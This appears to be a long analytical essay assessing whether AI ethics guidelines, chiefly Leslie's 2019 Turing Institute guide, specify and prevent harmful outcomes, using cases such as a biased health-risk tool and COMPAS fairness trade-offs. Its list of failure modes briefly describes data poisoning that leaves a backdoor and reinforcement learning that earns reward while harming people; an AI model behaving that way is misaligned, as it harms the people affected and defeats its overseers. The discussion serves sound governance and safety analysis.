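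Relevance is the only criterion likely to have exposed the fault, and even an expert consulted under Leslie's guide might well have approved the use of cost, because it was the normal choice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Leslie himself attributes the fault to how the developers formulated the problem, which he treats separately from faults in the dataset.

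Article 10 comes closer, because developers would have to write down the assumption that cost measures illness. They would also have to examine their data for bias, but even a careful examination could find almost none if it used cost as the target. Janssen and colleagues propose checking for changes in an algorithm's outcomes, which would have missed this bias because using cost as the target built it in from the start. Their most useful proposal for this case is to let outside experts inspect the system, which is roughly how Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem.

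The repair also used data. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 per cent when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut that excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. This required a decision that the tool should find sick people as well as expensive ones, but no corrections to the records.

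### Requirements written as tests on data

McGregor and Hostetler, who want to govern AI with automatic tests, would say the hospital's tool needed a test rather than a factsheet. In their approach, which they call continuous assurance, a developer runs such tests after every change to the system and keeps monitoring it after release. A system that violates a requirement shuts down or alerts a person.

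The test data are divided by purpose. Scope data mark the limits within which the developer has verified the system. Edge-case data cover difficult situations just inside those limits. Incident data recreate past accidents so the developer can check that each new version handles them. The team that collects the data must keep the final test data away from the engineers who build the system, because they will tune the system to pass the test if they can see it.

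Testing on realistic data can keep developers from badly overrating a product. In a competition Facebook launched in 2019 to detect faked videos, the entry that ranked first on videos Facebook had made was about 83 per cent accurate on them. On videos from real users, it was only about 57 per cent accurate and ranked 905th. Testing on data from new patients could also have exposed the weak COVID-19 models, once someone had that data.

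It can also measure differences in error rates between groups, resistance to noise, and whether real-world inputs have drifted away from the test data. If developers know how often difficult situations arise, they can also estimate the likelihood of an accident. This is a real improvement on a form in which a team describes its own intentions, and it provides much of what the 2019 guide leaves to judgement.

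A test still depends on someone choosing what to measure and what counts as the right answer. If the makers of the health-risk tool had required scores to be equally accurate for Black and White patients, and had tested this automatically every night with cost as the right answer, the tool would have passed every time. McGregor and Hostetler acknowledge that "aspects of performance that are not directly measured are unknown". Amazon's standard test for devices that listen for the word "Alexa" consisted mostly of speakers with one American accent, so it could not reveal that such devices worked less well for Black people.

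Timing is also a problem, because the best test data come from the system in use, but the developer needs them before release. McGregor and Hostetler advise starting with a tightly restricted system and expanding it as real data arrive. They also accept that developers can seldom list every input a machine learning system might receive, so most tests yield a statistical estimate rather than a guarantee. Their evidence comes from invented companies and from past incidents that a suitable dataset "could have prevented", but the right dataset is much easier to identify after an incident than before it.

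### Harms from what a system does

In one of these incidents, the navigation app Waze directed drivers in Los Angeles to roads that had unusually little traffic because the area was on fire. The danger came from sending drivers into a burning area, which could have happened even if the traffic data contained no errors and a factsheet showed them to be representative and up to date.

Other harms come from people reacting to a system. Researchers who tested a filter for abusive comments found that it gave one sentence a toxicity score of 84 per cent, but only 20 per cent once they had misspelled "idiot". Users trying to evade a filter will keep inventing new spellings, and a record of the training data cannot describe what they will try next. A developer can add each trick to the test data once it is known, but by then some abuse has got through.

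A voice assistant can do harm even when its speech recognition works perfectly. McGregor and Hostetler mention a case in which Alexa suggested that a ten-year-old play a game that involved putting a penny into an electrical socket. They trace it to a part of the system that comes after speech recognition, so better recordings of children's voices would not have helped. The danger arose because the device could pass on a suggestion to a child without anyone checking it first.

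The same is true of systems that move. A robot in a Chinese shopping mall travelled onto an escalator, fell and struck people. McGregor and Hostetler would collect data that mark escalators as out of bounds and test whether the robot recognises them. This is sensible, but somebody first has to notice the escalator and decide that the robot must never go near it.

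## Whether the guidelines say which outcomes must not happen

The rule that keeps a robot off an escalator starts as a general wish not to hurt people, and a guideline can be more precise than the wish but less precise than the rule. The first premise of the criticism, that the guidelines do not specify undesired outcomes, may therefore be true in one sense and false in another. Leslie's example of a model that looks for cancer in blood samples can illustrate four degrees of precision.

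| Degree of precision | For the blood test | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Do no harm | Discuss it with the team |
| Category of harm | Unreliable or unsafe results | Ask whether the team has thought about it |
| Failure mode | The laboratory changes its equipment, and a model trained on older samples becomes less accurate | Look for this fault |
| Outcome with a threshold | In any month, the model clears more than 2 of every 100 patients who have cancer | Count the cases and fail the model |

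The figure of 2 is invented, and choosing the real one would be a medical decision. But given a figure, two people who otherwise disagree can look at the same records and agree on whether the outcome has occurred.

A failure mode describes how a system might go wrong, but not what happens to people when it does. A loss of accuracy that causes serious harm in one system would, in a spam filter, put a newsletter in the wrong folder. A guide can therefore describe failure modes in technical detail without specifying which outcomes must not happen.

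Critics of AI ethics often complain that calls for justice or inclusivity may be too vague for engineers to act on when they design or train a model. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "Scoping Argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They describe the argument without judging whether it is right, which would require looking at particular texts.

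### The harms and failure modes in the 2019 guide

Near the start of the 2019 guide, Leslie sets out six kinds of harm that AI systems can cause.

| Category | What Leslie describes under it |
|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Systems reproduce existing inequality, their designers' preconceptions, or the gaps in an unrepresentative sample |
| Denial of individual autonomy, recourse and rights | People affected by a decision cannot hold anyone responsible for it |
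| Non-transparent, unexplainable or unjustifiable outcomes | Nobody can explain a result that may rest on discriminatory patterns in the data |
| Invasions of privacy | Developers take or reveal personal data without proper consent, or systems profile and nudge people without their knowledge |
| Isolation and disintegration of social connection | Automation replaces human contact, and personalised services polarise people |
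| Unreliable, unsafe or poor-quality outcomes | Careless work injures people's wellbeing, damages public trust or wastes public money |

Some of these categories of harm are much closer to checkable outcomes than others. An investigator could establish that a system had revealed a patient's records. Establishing that a service had polarised its users would be far harder, because people disagree about how to measure polarisation and what else causes it. An unexplainable result is not always a harm. Leslie accepts that it may be tolerable in some uses, and worries about it mainly where it could conceal discrimination.

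The table also doesn't rank the harms. It lists injury to a person's wellbeing and inefficient spending in the same row, without specifying how much more a team should do to avoid one than the other.

The chapter on safety is more technical. In it, Leslie names five ways in which a machine learning system can fail:

- Concept drift: the model learned from historical data, and the population has since changed, so what it learned no longer holds.
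- Brittleness: the system meets an unfamiliar situation and makes a serious mistake, because it cannot put the situation in context.
- Adversarial attack: someone alters an input, often imperceptibly, to make the model misread it. Changing a few pixels can make a model take a stop sign for a speed limit sign.
- Data poisoning: corrupted training data may leave a "backdoor" in the model, which then works normally until it receives an input the attacker has chosen.
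- Misdirected reinforcement learning behaviour: a system that learns by trial and error to maximise a reward finds a course of action that earns the reward but harms people, because its designers had not foreseen it.

This chapter shows that the guide contains more than values. Leslie says where some of the failures would matter most, such as in automated transport and systems that support medical decisions, and he recommends countermeasures for several of them.

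Leslie does not say how much failure is too much. He writes that an acceptable error rate may depend on the needs of the application, or that the field may already have a benchmark. He also suggests that if some errors are worse than others, the team can give them more weight in its measure of performance. This would let a team record severity, but Leslie doesn't require it or say whose losses to count.

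Another difficulty is that Leslie defines a reliable system as one that behaves exactly as its designers intended. The American health-risk tool met that standard, because its designers intended it to predict cost and it did. Dobbe describes a core assumption of system safety that explains the problem: technical choices about a model cannot make an AI system safe by themselves, so the analysis has to include where people use the system and whom it affects. Leslie considers affected people mostly under fairness and in the Stakeholder Impact Assessment, while his safety chapter is about whether the system works.

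Leslie calls discriminatory non-harm a "minimum required threshold of fairness" in the guide, but he gives no number, and his wording varies in strength. He says developers should "prioritise" reducing bias, but also that they should ensure their models have no discriminatory impact. A team that halves a disparity has arguably met the first requirement but certainly not the second.

The fairness chapter has one requirement that an auditor could use to fail a system outright. Implementers should be able to show that the same rules, applied to the same inputs, always give the same output. An auditor could check this by running one person's case twice. The requirement is exact and applies to any system, but it only guarantees consistency. The health-risk tool would have passed even though it consistently underestimated how ill Black patients were.

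Leslie names categories of harm and ways systems fail, so the premise is false if it means that he ignores them. It is true in a narrower sense, because he doesn't say at what level a harm becomes unacceptable, grade harms by severity, or connect them to conditions of a particular system. The 2020 article does better on the last point because it mentions that Bluetooth signals pass through walls, but it doesn't say how many false contacts would make an app unfit to use.

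### How one principle permits incompatible outcomes

The missing thresholds would matter less if every team that followed a principle avoided the same outcomes. Fairness is the best place to test this, because Leslie supplies mathematical definitions of it. The team chooses from a table of six. In the definitions below, the model "selects" people, for example for a benefit or for closer scrutiny:

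- Statistical parity: the model selects an equal or similar proportion of each group.
- True positive rate parity: of the people it ought to select, the model finds the same proportion in each group.
- False positive rate parity: of the people it ought not to select, the model wrongly selects the same proportion in each group.
- Positive predictive value parity: of the people it does select, the same proportion in each group are correct selections.
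- Individual fairness: people who are alike in the ways that matter for the task receive similar treatment. The team has to decide how to measure likeness.
- Counterfactual fairness: a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to a different group.

Leslie warns that there are "unavoidable trade-offs and inconsistences" between the definitions. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which he cites, illustrates these conflicts with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups.

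ProPublica was applying false positive rate parity and Northpointe was applying positive predictive value parity. Using ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County in Florida, Chouldechova confirmed both findings. She then showed that a single equation connects them:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The symbols refer to one group of defendants at a time:

- p is the base rate, the proportion of the group who reoffend.
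- PPV is the positive predictive value, the proportion of those rated high-risk who reoffend.
- TPR is the true positive rate, the proportion of reoffenders whom the tool rated high-risk. Chouldechova writes it as one minus the false negative rate, which is the same quantity.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the proportion of those who do not reoffend whom the tool rated high-risk anyway.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N defendants, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates TPR × pN of them as high-risk. Its correct and incorrect high-risk ratings are in the ratio PPV to 1 − PPV, so it incorrectly rates TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV people as high-risk. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

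Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in two groups, but half of group A reoffends and only a fifth of group B does. The equation gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 per cent, for group B. With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk (80 per cent) | 400 | 160 |
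| Everyone rated high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20 per cent | 40/800 = 5 per cent |

This tool satisfies two of Leslie's definitions, since in each group it identifies 80 per cent of reoffenders and 80 per cent of its high-risk ratings are correct. It fails two others. People who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly rated high-risk in group A as in group B, and the tool rates half of group A as high-risk but only a fifth of group B. Totals like these cannot show whether it satisfies individual or counterfactual fairness.

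Equalising the false positive rates makes the tool unfair in another way. If the court accepts a rate of 20 per cent in group B, as in group A, and the tool still finds 160 reoffenders in group B, it will also wrongly rate 160 people there as high-risk. Only half of the high-risk ratings in group B would then be correct, compared with four in five in group A. If the court instead lowers group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent and keeps PPV at 0.8, the tool can find only 100 of that group's 500 reoffenders.

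In the Broward County data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times that for white defendants even if the positive predictive value and true positive rate were the same for both groups. COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did, which widened the gap.

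The conflict can be avoided in two cases. If the base rates are equal, both groups can have the same false positive rate. If PPV is 1, the tool produces no false positives, so the rate is zero for everyone. In practice, groups seldom have identical base rates, and tools make mistakes.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) gives a related proof for tools that assign a score between 0 and 1 rather than a high or low rating. One condition, calibration, requires that in both groups 30 per cent of the people who score 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. A group's total score then equals the number of its members who reoffend. The two balance conditions require that people who reoffend have the same average score, y, in both groups, and that those who do not reoffend have the same average score, x, in both.

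Group A has a base rate of 0.5, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, which simplifies to x + y = 1. Group B has a base rate of 0.2, so 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2, which simplifies to 4x + y = 1. Both equations hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the tool predicts everyone's future perfectly.

Which failure matters depends on what people do with the rating. Chouldechova considers a policy under which defendants rated high-risk receive the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is then the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap between the two false positive rates. If a high-risk rating adds a year in prison, the 15-point gap in the example means that people in group A who will not reoffend serve nearly eight weeks longer, on average, than those in group B. But some courts use risk ratings to decide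 who receives help, and in the American hospital a high score led to extra care, so people wrongly rated high-risk in those places might benefit from the mistake.

Two teams could therefore follow Leslie's guide, choose different definitions of fairness, and each build a tool that is unfair in the way the other was trying to prevent. Both could publish an honest Fairness Position Statement, which would usefully let outsiders see which definition each team had chosen. But outsiders could not use the principle of discriminatory non-harm to show that either team had violated it.

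### What a general guide can leave open

One defence of the guidelines is that naming outcomes is the project team's job. This defence is even stronger for numerical limits, because an error rate that is tolerable in a machine that sorts letters would be alarming in a cancer test.

This explains why Leslie sets no threshold, but not why he doesn't ask each team to set its own. In the impact assessment, the team answers whether it has "adequately considered" risks to health and safety, which it can do without giving a figure. The Fairness Position Statement comes closer because the team has to make its criteria explicit, but the team could choose equal false positive rates without saying whether a gap of one percentage point or fifteen would stop the launch. Leslie also lets the team consider technical feasibility when it chooses a definition of fairness. That is sensible up to a point, but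 a team might choose whichever kind of fairness its software already measures. Adding a question to the form about what result would make the team withdraw the system would address much of this criticism.

Turning a principle into a figure or a rule can be hard, even for people who want to. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents that write software. An agent that adds a feature may also decide how long the feature keeps users' data and whether to log personal details, possibly without any human having deliberately made either choice. The principle "respect privacy" doesn't specify how many days to keep the data. Developers can put ethical principles in the text files that instruct these agents, but Cheong and colleagues list how to translate such principles into verifiable constraints as an open research question.

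Another defence is that the people affected should help decide what counts as harm. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. In the court example, a defendant who will not reoffend is most at risk from a high false positive rate, a judge needs to know how often a high-risk rating is correct, and a future victim needs the tool to miss as few reoffenders as possible. An engineer has no special authority to choose among these interests. Leslie's impact assessment already gives the public a say in projects with significant effects.

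He is right about who should take part. But people can make this choice in a public consultation only if somebody presents it to them, and a defendant would not learn from the questions about autonomy and social cohesion on Leslie's form that reducing one kind of error may increase another. Once people have chosen, the team still has to write the choice down precisely enough to check. A guide could leave the decision to the public and still require that one be made.

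The hardest objection for the critics to answer is that any list of bad outcomes will be incomplete. Leslie writes, in his passage on reinforcement learning, that anticipating all the world's pitfalls is "veritably impossible". A team might also treat a finished list as permission to ignore any outcome not on it.

However, outcomes are usually easier to list than causes. A lift door can open at the wrong moment for dozens of reasons, but all of them can lead to the same loss, a person falling into the shaft. The team behind a cancer test cannot foresee everything that might make the model miss a tumour, but it can say from the start that a missed tumour is an outcome to prevent. The impossibility that Leslie describes is therefore a better reason to forgo a complete list of failure modes than to leave outcomes unspecified. Engineers can use hazard analysis to work backwards from a known outcome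 to conditions that might cause it.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because some outcomes are new as well as their causes. A team automating a public service might never have considered that its users would lose their only regular human contact. Leslie's broad categories help here because they prompt people to look for harms that no threshold covers, and his later reviews include checks for unintended harm. A guide could require thresholds for harms that have already been defined and keep the broad categories for the rest.

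### Which bad outcomes count as safety

So far, discrimination and invasion of privacy have counted as undesired outcomes like any other. Many people who work on AI would call them matters of ethics, not safety. On that view, many of the outcomes Leslie names are irrelevant to whether his guide could be a basis for safety.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend what they call the Safety Conception: research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and use of AI. These harms include bias, misinformation and privacy violations as well as terrorism and systems that escape human control. They contrast this with the Catastrophic Conception, which restricts the field mainly to large-scale disasters from future systems, and with the view that safety research must use the methods of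 engineering.

One of their arguments is that the line between social and catastrophic harms separates problems with the same causes. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because both were in the text it learned from. Methods for making a model resist manipulation, or for understanding its internal workings, are also much the same whichever harm they are meant to prevent. This is a good reason to study the harms together.

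Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical argument is weaker. They imagine research communities organised around the different conceptions, and conclude that the one following the Safety Conception would probably reduce harm most, because it would choose projects purely by how much harm they were likely to prevent. But that assumption nearly guarantees its success. Real funders have to guess how much harm a project will prevent, and a broader definition doesn't improve their guesses. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to the worry that work on catastrophes would lose out by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority and would keep its place if it deserved one. They suspect it wouldn't deserve more priority than other work, but they don't argue the point.

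Even the Safety Conception leaves out part of responsible AI. The purpose of accountability is often justice for people a system has already harmed, and some people value transparency for its own sake. Leslie could therefore be right to include both in his guide even if neither made any system safer.

In a footnote, the two philosophers add that safety research generally assumes that an outcome is harmful and that people could measure whether it had occurred if they had enough information. Under the broad definition, discrimination can count as a safety harm on the same conditions as an explosion. Leslie therefore gets credit for naming more of the outcomes that matter, but a team also has to define discrimination in a way someone can check, which requires choosing one of the six definitions.

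Other definitions would divide his guide differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm when nobody is attacking it, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. Under that definition, concept drift, brittleness and misdirected reinforcement learning would be safety problems, while adversarial attacks and data poisoning would be security problems. The paper also notes that influential reports, including the *International AI Safety Report*, often use "safety" for the full range of risks from advanced AI.

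In practice, researchers are closer to the narrow view. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83 per cent of collaborations were within either the safety or the ethics community. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same period. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned AI harming people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers.

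The definitions explain part of that contrast. Silva chose the narrow meaning of safety common among leading developers and normally classified work on social bias in language models as ethics. Mentioning catastrophic risk alone did not count as mentioning harm to people, so a paper on preventing an engineered pandemic could fall outside the 11 per cent. The study reveals more about research on race, where Silva recorded the vocabulary of each abstract separately from its category. Of 254 papers focused on race, three described the racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others found that filters for toxic language, which developers install as a safety measure, disadvantaged speakers of African American English.

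The British government has also changed the scope of its AI institute. When the AI Safety Institute was established in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would study risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter published by UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which others were addressing. He told Parliament in a written statement that the staff had always had these priorities. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute,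 which studies the social effects of data and AI.

Leslie also uses "safety" more narrowly than the Safety Conception does. He puts discrimination first in his table of harms but deals with it under fairness, and keeps the word "safety" for the technical qualities of the system. Apart from the passage on misdirected reinforcement learning, his 2019 guide contains almost nothing about engineered pandemics or the loss of human control, so the first premise is close to true for someone worried about those outcomes. Someone who counts every harm from AI as a matter of safety will find that Leslie names many of the right harms, but can object that he doesn't ask anyone to say how much of each would be too much.

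## Whether the guidelines say how to prevent those outcomes

A team that has agreed how many cancers its blood test may miss still needs a way to stay within that limit. The second premise of the criticism is that the guidelines do not provide one. Leslie's 2019 guide is a fairer test of this premise than his 2020 article, because only the guide has a chapter on safety that recommends countermeasures.

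### The countermeasures in the 2019 guide

The chapter starts with how to measure a model's performance. Leslie suggests looking beyond accuracy, the proportion of cases a model gets right, when the event that matters is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 blood samples come from people with cancer. A model that clears everybody is 99 per cent accurate, but its recall, or true positive rate, is zero because it misses every cancer. The companion measure, precision, is the positive predictive value. Leslie's explanation of the two is muddled, but any data scientist can calculate them, so here the guide does point to a usable way to produce evidence.

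For several of the failures it describes, the chapter names specific countermeasures, but it sets a pass mark for none of them.

| Countermeasure | Failure it addresses | How far the guide explains it | Who works out the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Adversarial attack | A sentence on the idea and a link to software | The technical team |
| Runtime detection | Adversarial attack | A sentence on the idea and the same link | The technical team |
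| Filtering of poisoned data | Data poisoning | Names it without describing a filter | The technical team |
| Simulation | Misdirected reinforcement learning | States its purpose | Not stated |
| Monitoring | Misdirected reinforcement learning | States its purpose | Not stated |
| Interpretability | Misdirected reinforcement learning | States its purpose here, with four guidelines in a later chapter | The project team |
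| Human override and shutdown | Misdirected reinforcement learning | States its purpose | Not stated |

In adversarial training, developers alter images as an attacker would, label them correctly and add them to the training data. For a driverless car, they would train the model on altered stop signs labelled "stop" so that it learns to disregard the alterations. The developers have to decide how large an alteration to defend against, since a model trained on faint changes may still misread a sign with a sticker on it. They also have to decide what share of the altered signs the model must identify correctly before the car goes on the road.

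Runtime detection checks each input for tampering while the system is in use. If the detector is too sensitive, the car will keep reacting to harmless dirt on signs, and if it is not sensitive enough, attacks will get through. The car also needs a safe response when the detector raises an alarm. Leslie doesn't discuss these choices, but he links to a collection of resources for defending against such attacks, which gives a competent engineer somewhere to start.

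The advice on poisoned data is less detailed. A filter might search for training examples that look unlike others with the same label, but Leslie only asks the technical team to become familiar with "the state of the art". He rightly adds that filters are not enough when data come from the internet or are labeled by paid strangers, and he recommends careful data management throughout the project. A model with a backdoor can still score well on ordinary test data, so good scores cannot confirm that a filter worked.

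Leslie advises managers to check that the technical team knows the research on concept drift and has a plan for changes in the data. He offers no technique for brittleness, but advises readers to put safety first when considering whether a brittle model is viable at all. That may be the best advice available to a department that could manage without the model.

An example makes the last four countermeasures easier to judge. A city might train a system to control its traffic lights and reward it for shortening drivers' average wait. The system might then learn to keep the lights on a busy road green for ten minutes at a time, so pedestrians lose patience and run across.

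Simulation could reveal this before launch if the simulated pedestrians lose patience as real ones do. Leslie recommends simulation so that engineers can program suitable constraints into the system. Here the constraint would be a maximum wait at the crossing, which somebody would have to choose. Monitoring could detect the same problem after launch if the city recorded how long pedestrians waited, but not if it recorded only traffic flow.

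Interpretability would help engineers see whether the system accounted for pedestrians at all. The guide gives more of a procedure for this than for the other countermeasures. A team first considers the setting and the possible impact, then uses standard interpretable techniques where it can, and takes further precautions if it needs a "black box" model that people cannot readily inspect. The last guideline is to consider what people can understand.

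An override would let an operator take control of the lights. Shutting the system down is safe only if the lights then return to a fixed timetable, because a busy junction with no signals is dangerous too. Even a working override may not prevent harm, because the operator has to be willing to use it. In their introduction to the Turing workbooks, Leslie and colleagues warn that staff may fear the consequences of departing from a system's recommendation, and may come to defer to it even when common sense suggests it is wrong.

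### What "AI Safety in Practice" adds

*AI Safety in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2024) is a training workbook for public bodies on the subject of this chapter, with transport as its setting. It keeps the guide's four safety objectives and adds that models should be reproducible, which in machine learning usually means that someone who repeats the work gets the same result.

The outline from the Alan Turing Institute mainly adds guidance on when to act. It describes best practices for meeting the four objectives at every stage of a project, along with case studies and group exercises. This should help a team that knows it should test for robustness but would otherwise leave testing until just before launch. The exercises are for practice, since the programme's case studies reflect typical public sector uses rather than specific AI projects.

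The workbook's stated aim is to develop "anticipatory and reflective skills", which are valuable but hard for outsiders to examine. The series also keeps the 2019 guide's advice to match effort to the stakes, so two teams could complete the same safety assessment to very different standards.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), a companion guide written for the UK's Department for Business and Trade, goes into more detail. It breaks each principle into "core attributes" and includes worked examples and a worksheet for assessing risk in context. The self-assessment for bias alone fills more than 30 pages. The guide explains that for a system that forecasts a trade surplus, safety in the sense of reliability may depend on whether the data are available, relevant and of good quality. An analyst could begin to turn these criteria into checks.

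According to the same guide, one key goal of AI ethics is to demonstrate that the people who rely on AI do so in "a considerate and risk-aware manner". A department could honestly demonstrate this and still publish a bad forecast, because the evidence concerns the conduct of its staff. A safety engineer would also want evidence about the forecasts.

### Guidance for managers

Leslie wrote the 2019 guide for civil servants who do not train models. His defenders can reply that such a guide should point to technical methods without containing them. Methods also go out of date, and detailed instructions from 2019 would be a poor basis for protecting a language model today.

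This reply is reasonable but incomplete. A head teacher doesn't need to know how to design a fire alarm, but she does need to know that the school must have one, how often to test it and what to do if it fails. Leslie's guide is fairly good on which safeguards are needed, but weak on how often to test them and what to do if they fail. A manager who follows it will ask whether the technical team knows the research on drift, and the team will say yes. Without needing any mathematics, the manager would learn more by asking how far accuracy may fall before the team withdraws the model, and how soon anyone would notice.

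The reply also assumes that a technical team has access to the model. A public body that buys a finished product may not have that access, and must then get the answers from the supplier, which has an interest in the sale.

The second premise is therefore correct about the 2019 guide, which names engineering methods but supplies few of them. This is a minor fault in a book for managers. A more serious fault is that the guide doesn't tell them to require results from those methods, so a team can follow its advice and still have no evidence of whether the system is safe. Three later proposals, including one Leslie worked on, partly correct this.

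### An internal audit that starts from principles

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, propose that companies audit their own AI systems before launch. Most of the team worked at Google. They agree that AI principles are vague, but argue that companies can use them as standards until better ones exist. The audit treats failure to meet a principle as the risk to analyse.

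An AI system can pass every engineering test its makers set and still violate the principles they announced. Raji and colleagues give the similar example of a power plant that produces electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings.

The audit has five stages, known by the initials SMACTR. Suppose a company plans to sell software that analyses faces, and one of its principles is to avoid unfair bias:

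1. Scoping: the auditors examine the intended use and decide which principles the product could violate. They might identify the risk that it makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women.
2. Mapping: they find out who built each part, who will use it and whom it will affect. They interview staff and begin a list of possible failures, using a standard engineering exercise called failure modes and effects analysis.
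3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that the developers should have kept, including records of the training data and of the model's performance. Gaps in the documents are themselves a finding.
4. Testing: they try to make the product fail, and rate each failure by its likelihood and severity. Here they would compare error rates for men and women with different skin tones.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles and draw up a plan to reduce the remaining risks. The company then decides whether to launch.

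The audit can lead a company to abandon a product, an option that the form for Leslie's impact assessment has no space for. Internal auditors can also see training data and unfinished models, which companies often keep from outsiders as trade secrets. This lets them trace a failure to its source in time to correct it.

The auditors have access but are less independent, because they are employees who report mainly to colleagues, who may have a launch date to meet. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that audit results can be ambiguous, so the company needs to identify beforehand who has the authority to act on them.

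The auditors still have no pass mark. Raji and colleagues note that in aviation a critical system may fail at most once in a billion hours of use. "Avoid unfair bias" sets no such limit, and the auditors cannot derive one from the principle. If the software misreads 3 per cent of one group's faces and 1 per cent of another's, somebody has to decide whether that is a failure. But the auditors will at least have measured the gap, which Leslie's safety self-assessment does not require a team to do.

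### The Responsible AI Question Bank

Some proposals break principles into questions. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee et al., 2024) arranges questions about risk under principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability, and links general questions to more detailed ones. The largest collections are useful mainly as reminders, because teams under pressure forget things.

To use such a bank, a team first picks out the questions that apply to its project. A manager might start with a general question, such as whether the team has dealt with unfair bias. A data scientist would then answer more detailed questions about who is missing from the data and which groups the team has tested. The detailed answers support or undermine the general one. If the data scientist has tested only one group, for example, the manager cannot properly answer yes. Lee and colleagues linked the questions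 this way to stop specialists from assessing their own part of a system in isolation. The team records the risks it finds and decides how to treat them.

The British government has similar tools. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* combines a guide, a set of critical questions and a workbook for recording each risk and its treatment. Two government booklets of questions, for developing and deploying a system, show how much depends on the wording. One question in the *Development phase activity booklet* is "Is the use case free from any risks to fundamental rights and freedoms?" Hardly any government use of AI could be strictly free from such risks, so a team that wants to proceed has to read the question loosely. Another question is whether security measures are "sufficient", with no indication of what they must withstand.

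The *Deployment phase activity booklet* includes a question on whether the team is confident that it can monitor the model's performance if outside conditions change. That confidence may be misplaced, but both booklets tell teams to justify every answer or provide evidence for it, which gives a reviewer something to challenge.

Raji and colleagues had already warned that yes-or-no questions encourage people to tick boxes. They recommend asking engineers to describe what they did, and tying a checklist to real failures and to the hazards of the whole system. A question about whether the team has tested for robustness would then become "Under which conditions did the model fail, and how often?", which the team could not answer without doing the test. Even then, a question bank can only reveal that nobody has chosen an acceptable failure rate, and people still have to choose one.

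### Ethical assurance

Christopher Burr and David Leslie made the most direct attempt to connect principles with evidence in *Ethical assurance* (2022). They adapted the assurance case to ethical goals such as fairness. Such a case has five parts:

- The top-level claim states what the case is supposed to establish.
- The context specifies the system, its users and the meaning of the terms in the claim.
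- The argument explains why a set of smaller claims, taken together, would establish the top-level claim.
- The smaller claims, called property claims, describe particular features of the system or of the project that produced it.
- The evidence supports each property claim.

The team reflects on what the principle requires in this project, acts to give the system the necessary properties, and justifies the result by assembling the case. Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, has worked with the Turing Institute on the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform, an open-source tool for building such cases. He discussed the platform in an episode of The Turing Podcast.

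Using this method, the hospital trust that wants to select patients for extra care could make the top-level claim that its tool selects them fairly with respect to ethnicity. The context covers the trust's adult patients and defines "fairly" to mean that, at the same score, patients from a minority group and other patients differ by no more than 0.3 chronic conditions on average (an invented figure). The argument is that the claim holds if the data are suitable, the scores mean the same thing for both groups, staff use them consistently and the trust will notice any change.

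| Property claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that could fill the space and prove little |
|---|---|---|
| The data represent the trust's patients | A comparison of the dataset with the full patient register | A statement that the team considered representativeness |
| Equal scores mean equal illness | Medical records of patients from both groups with similar scores | Confirmation that the model does not use ethnicity |
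| Staff use the scores consistently | Records of which patients doctors accepted and rejected | Attendance lists from a training day |
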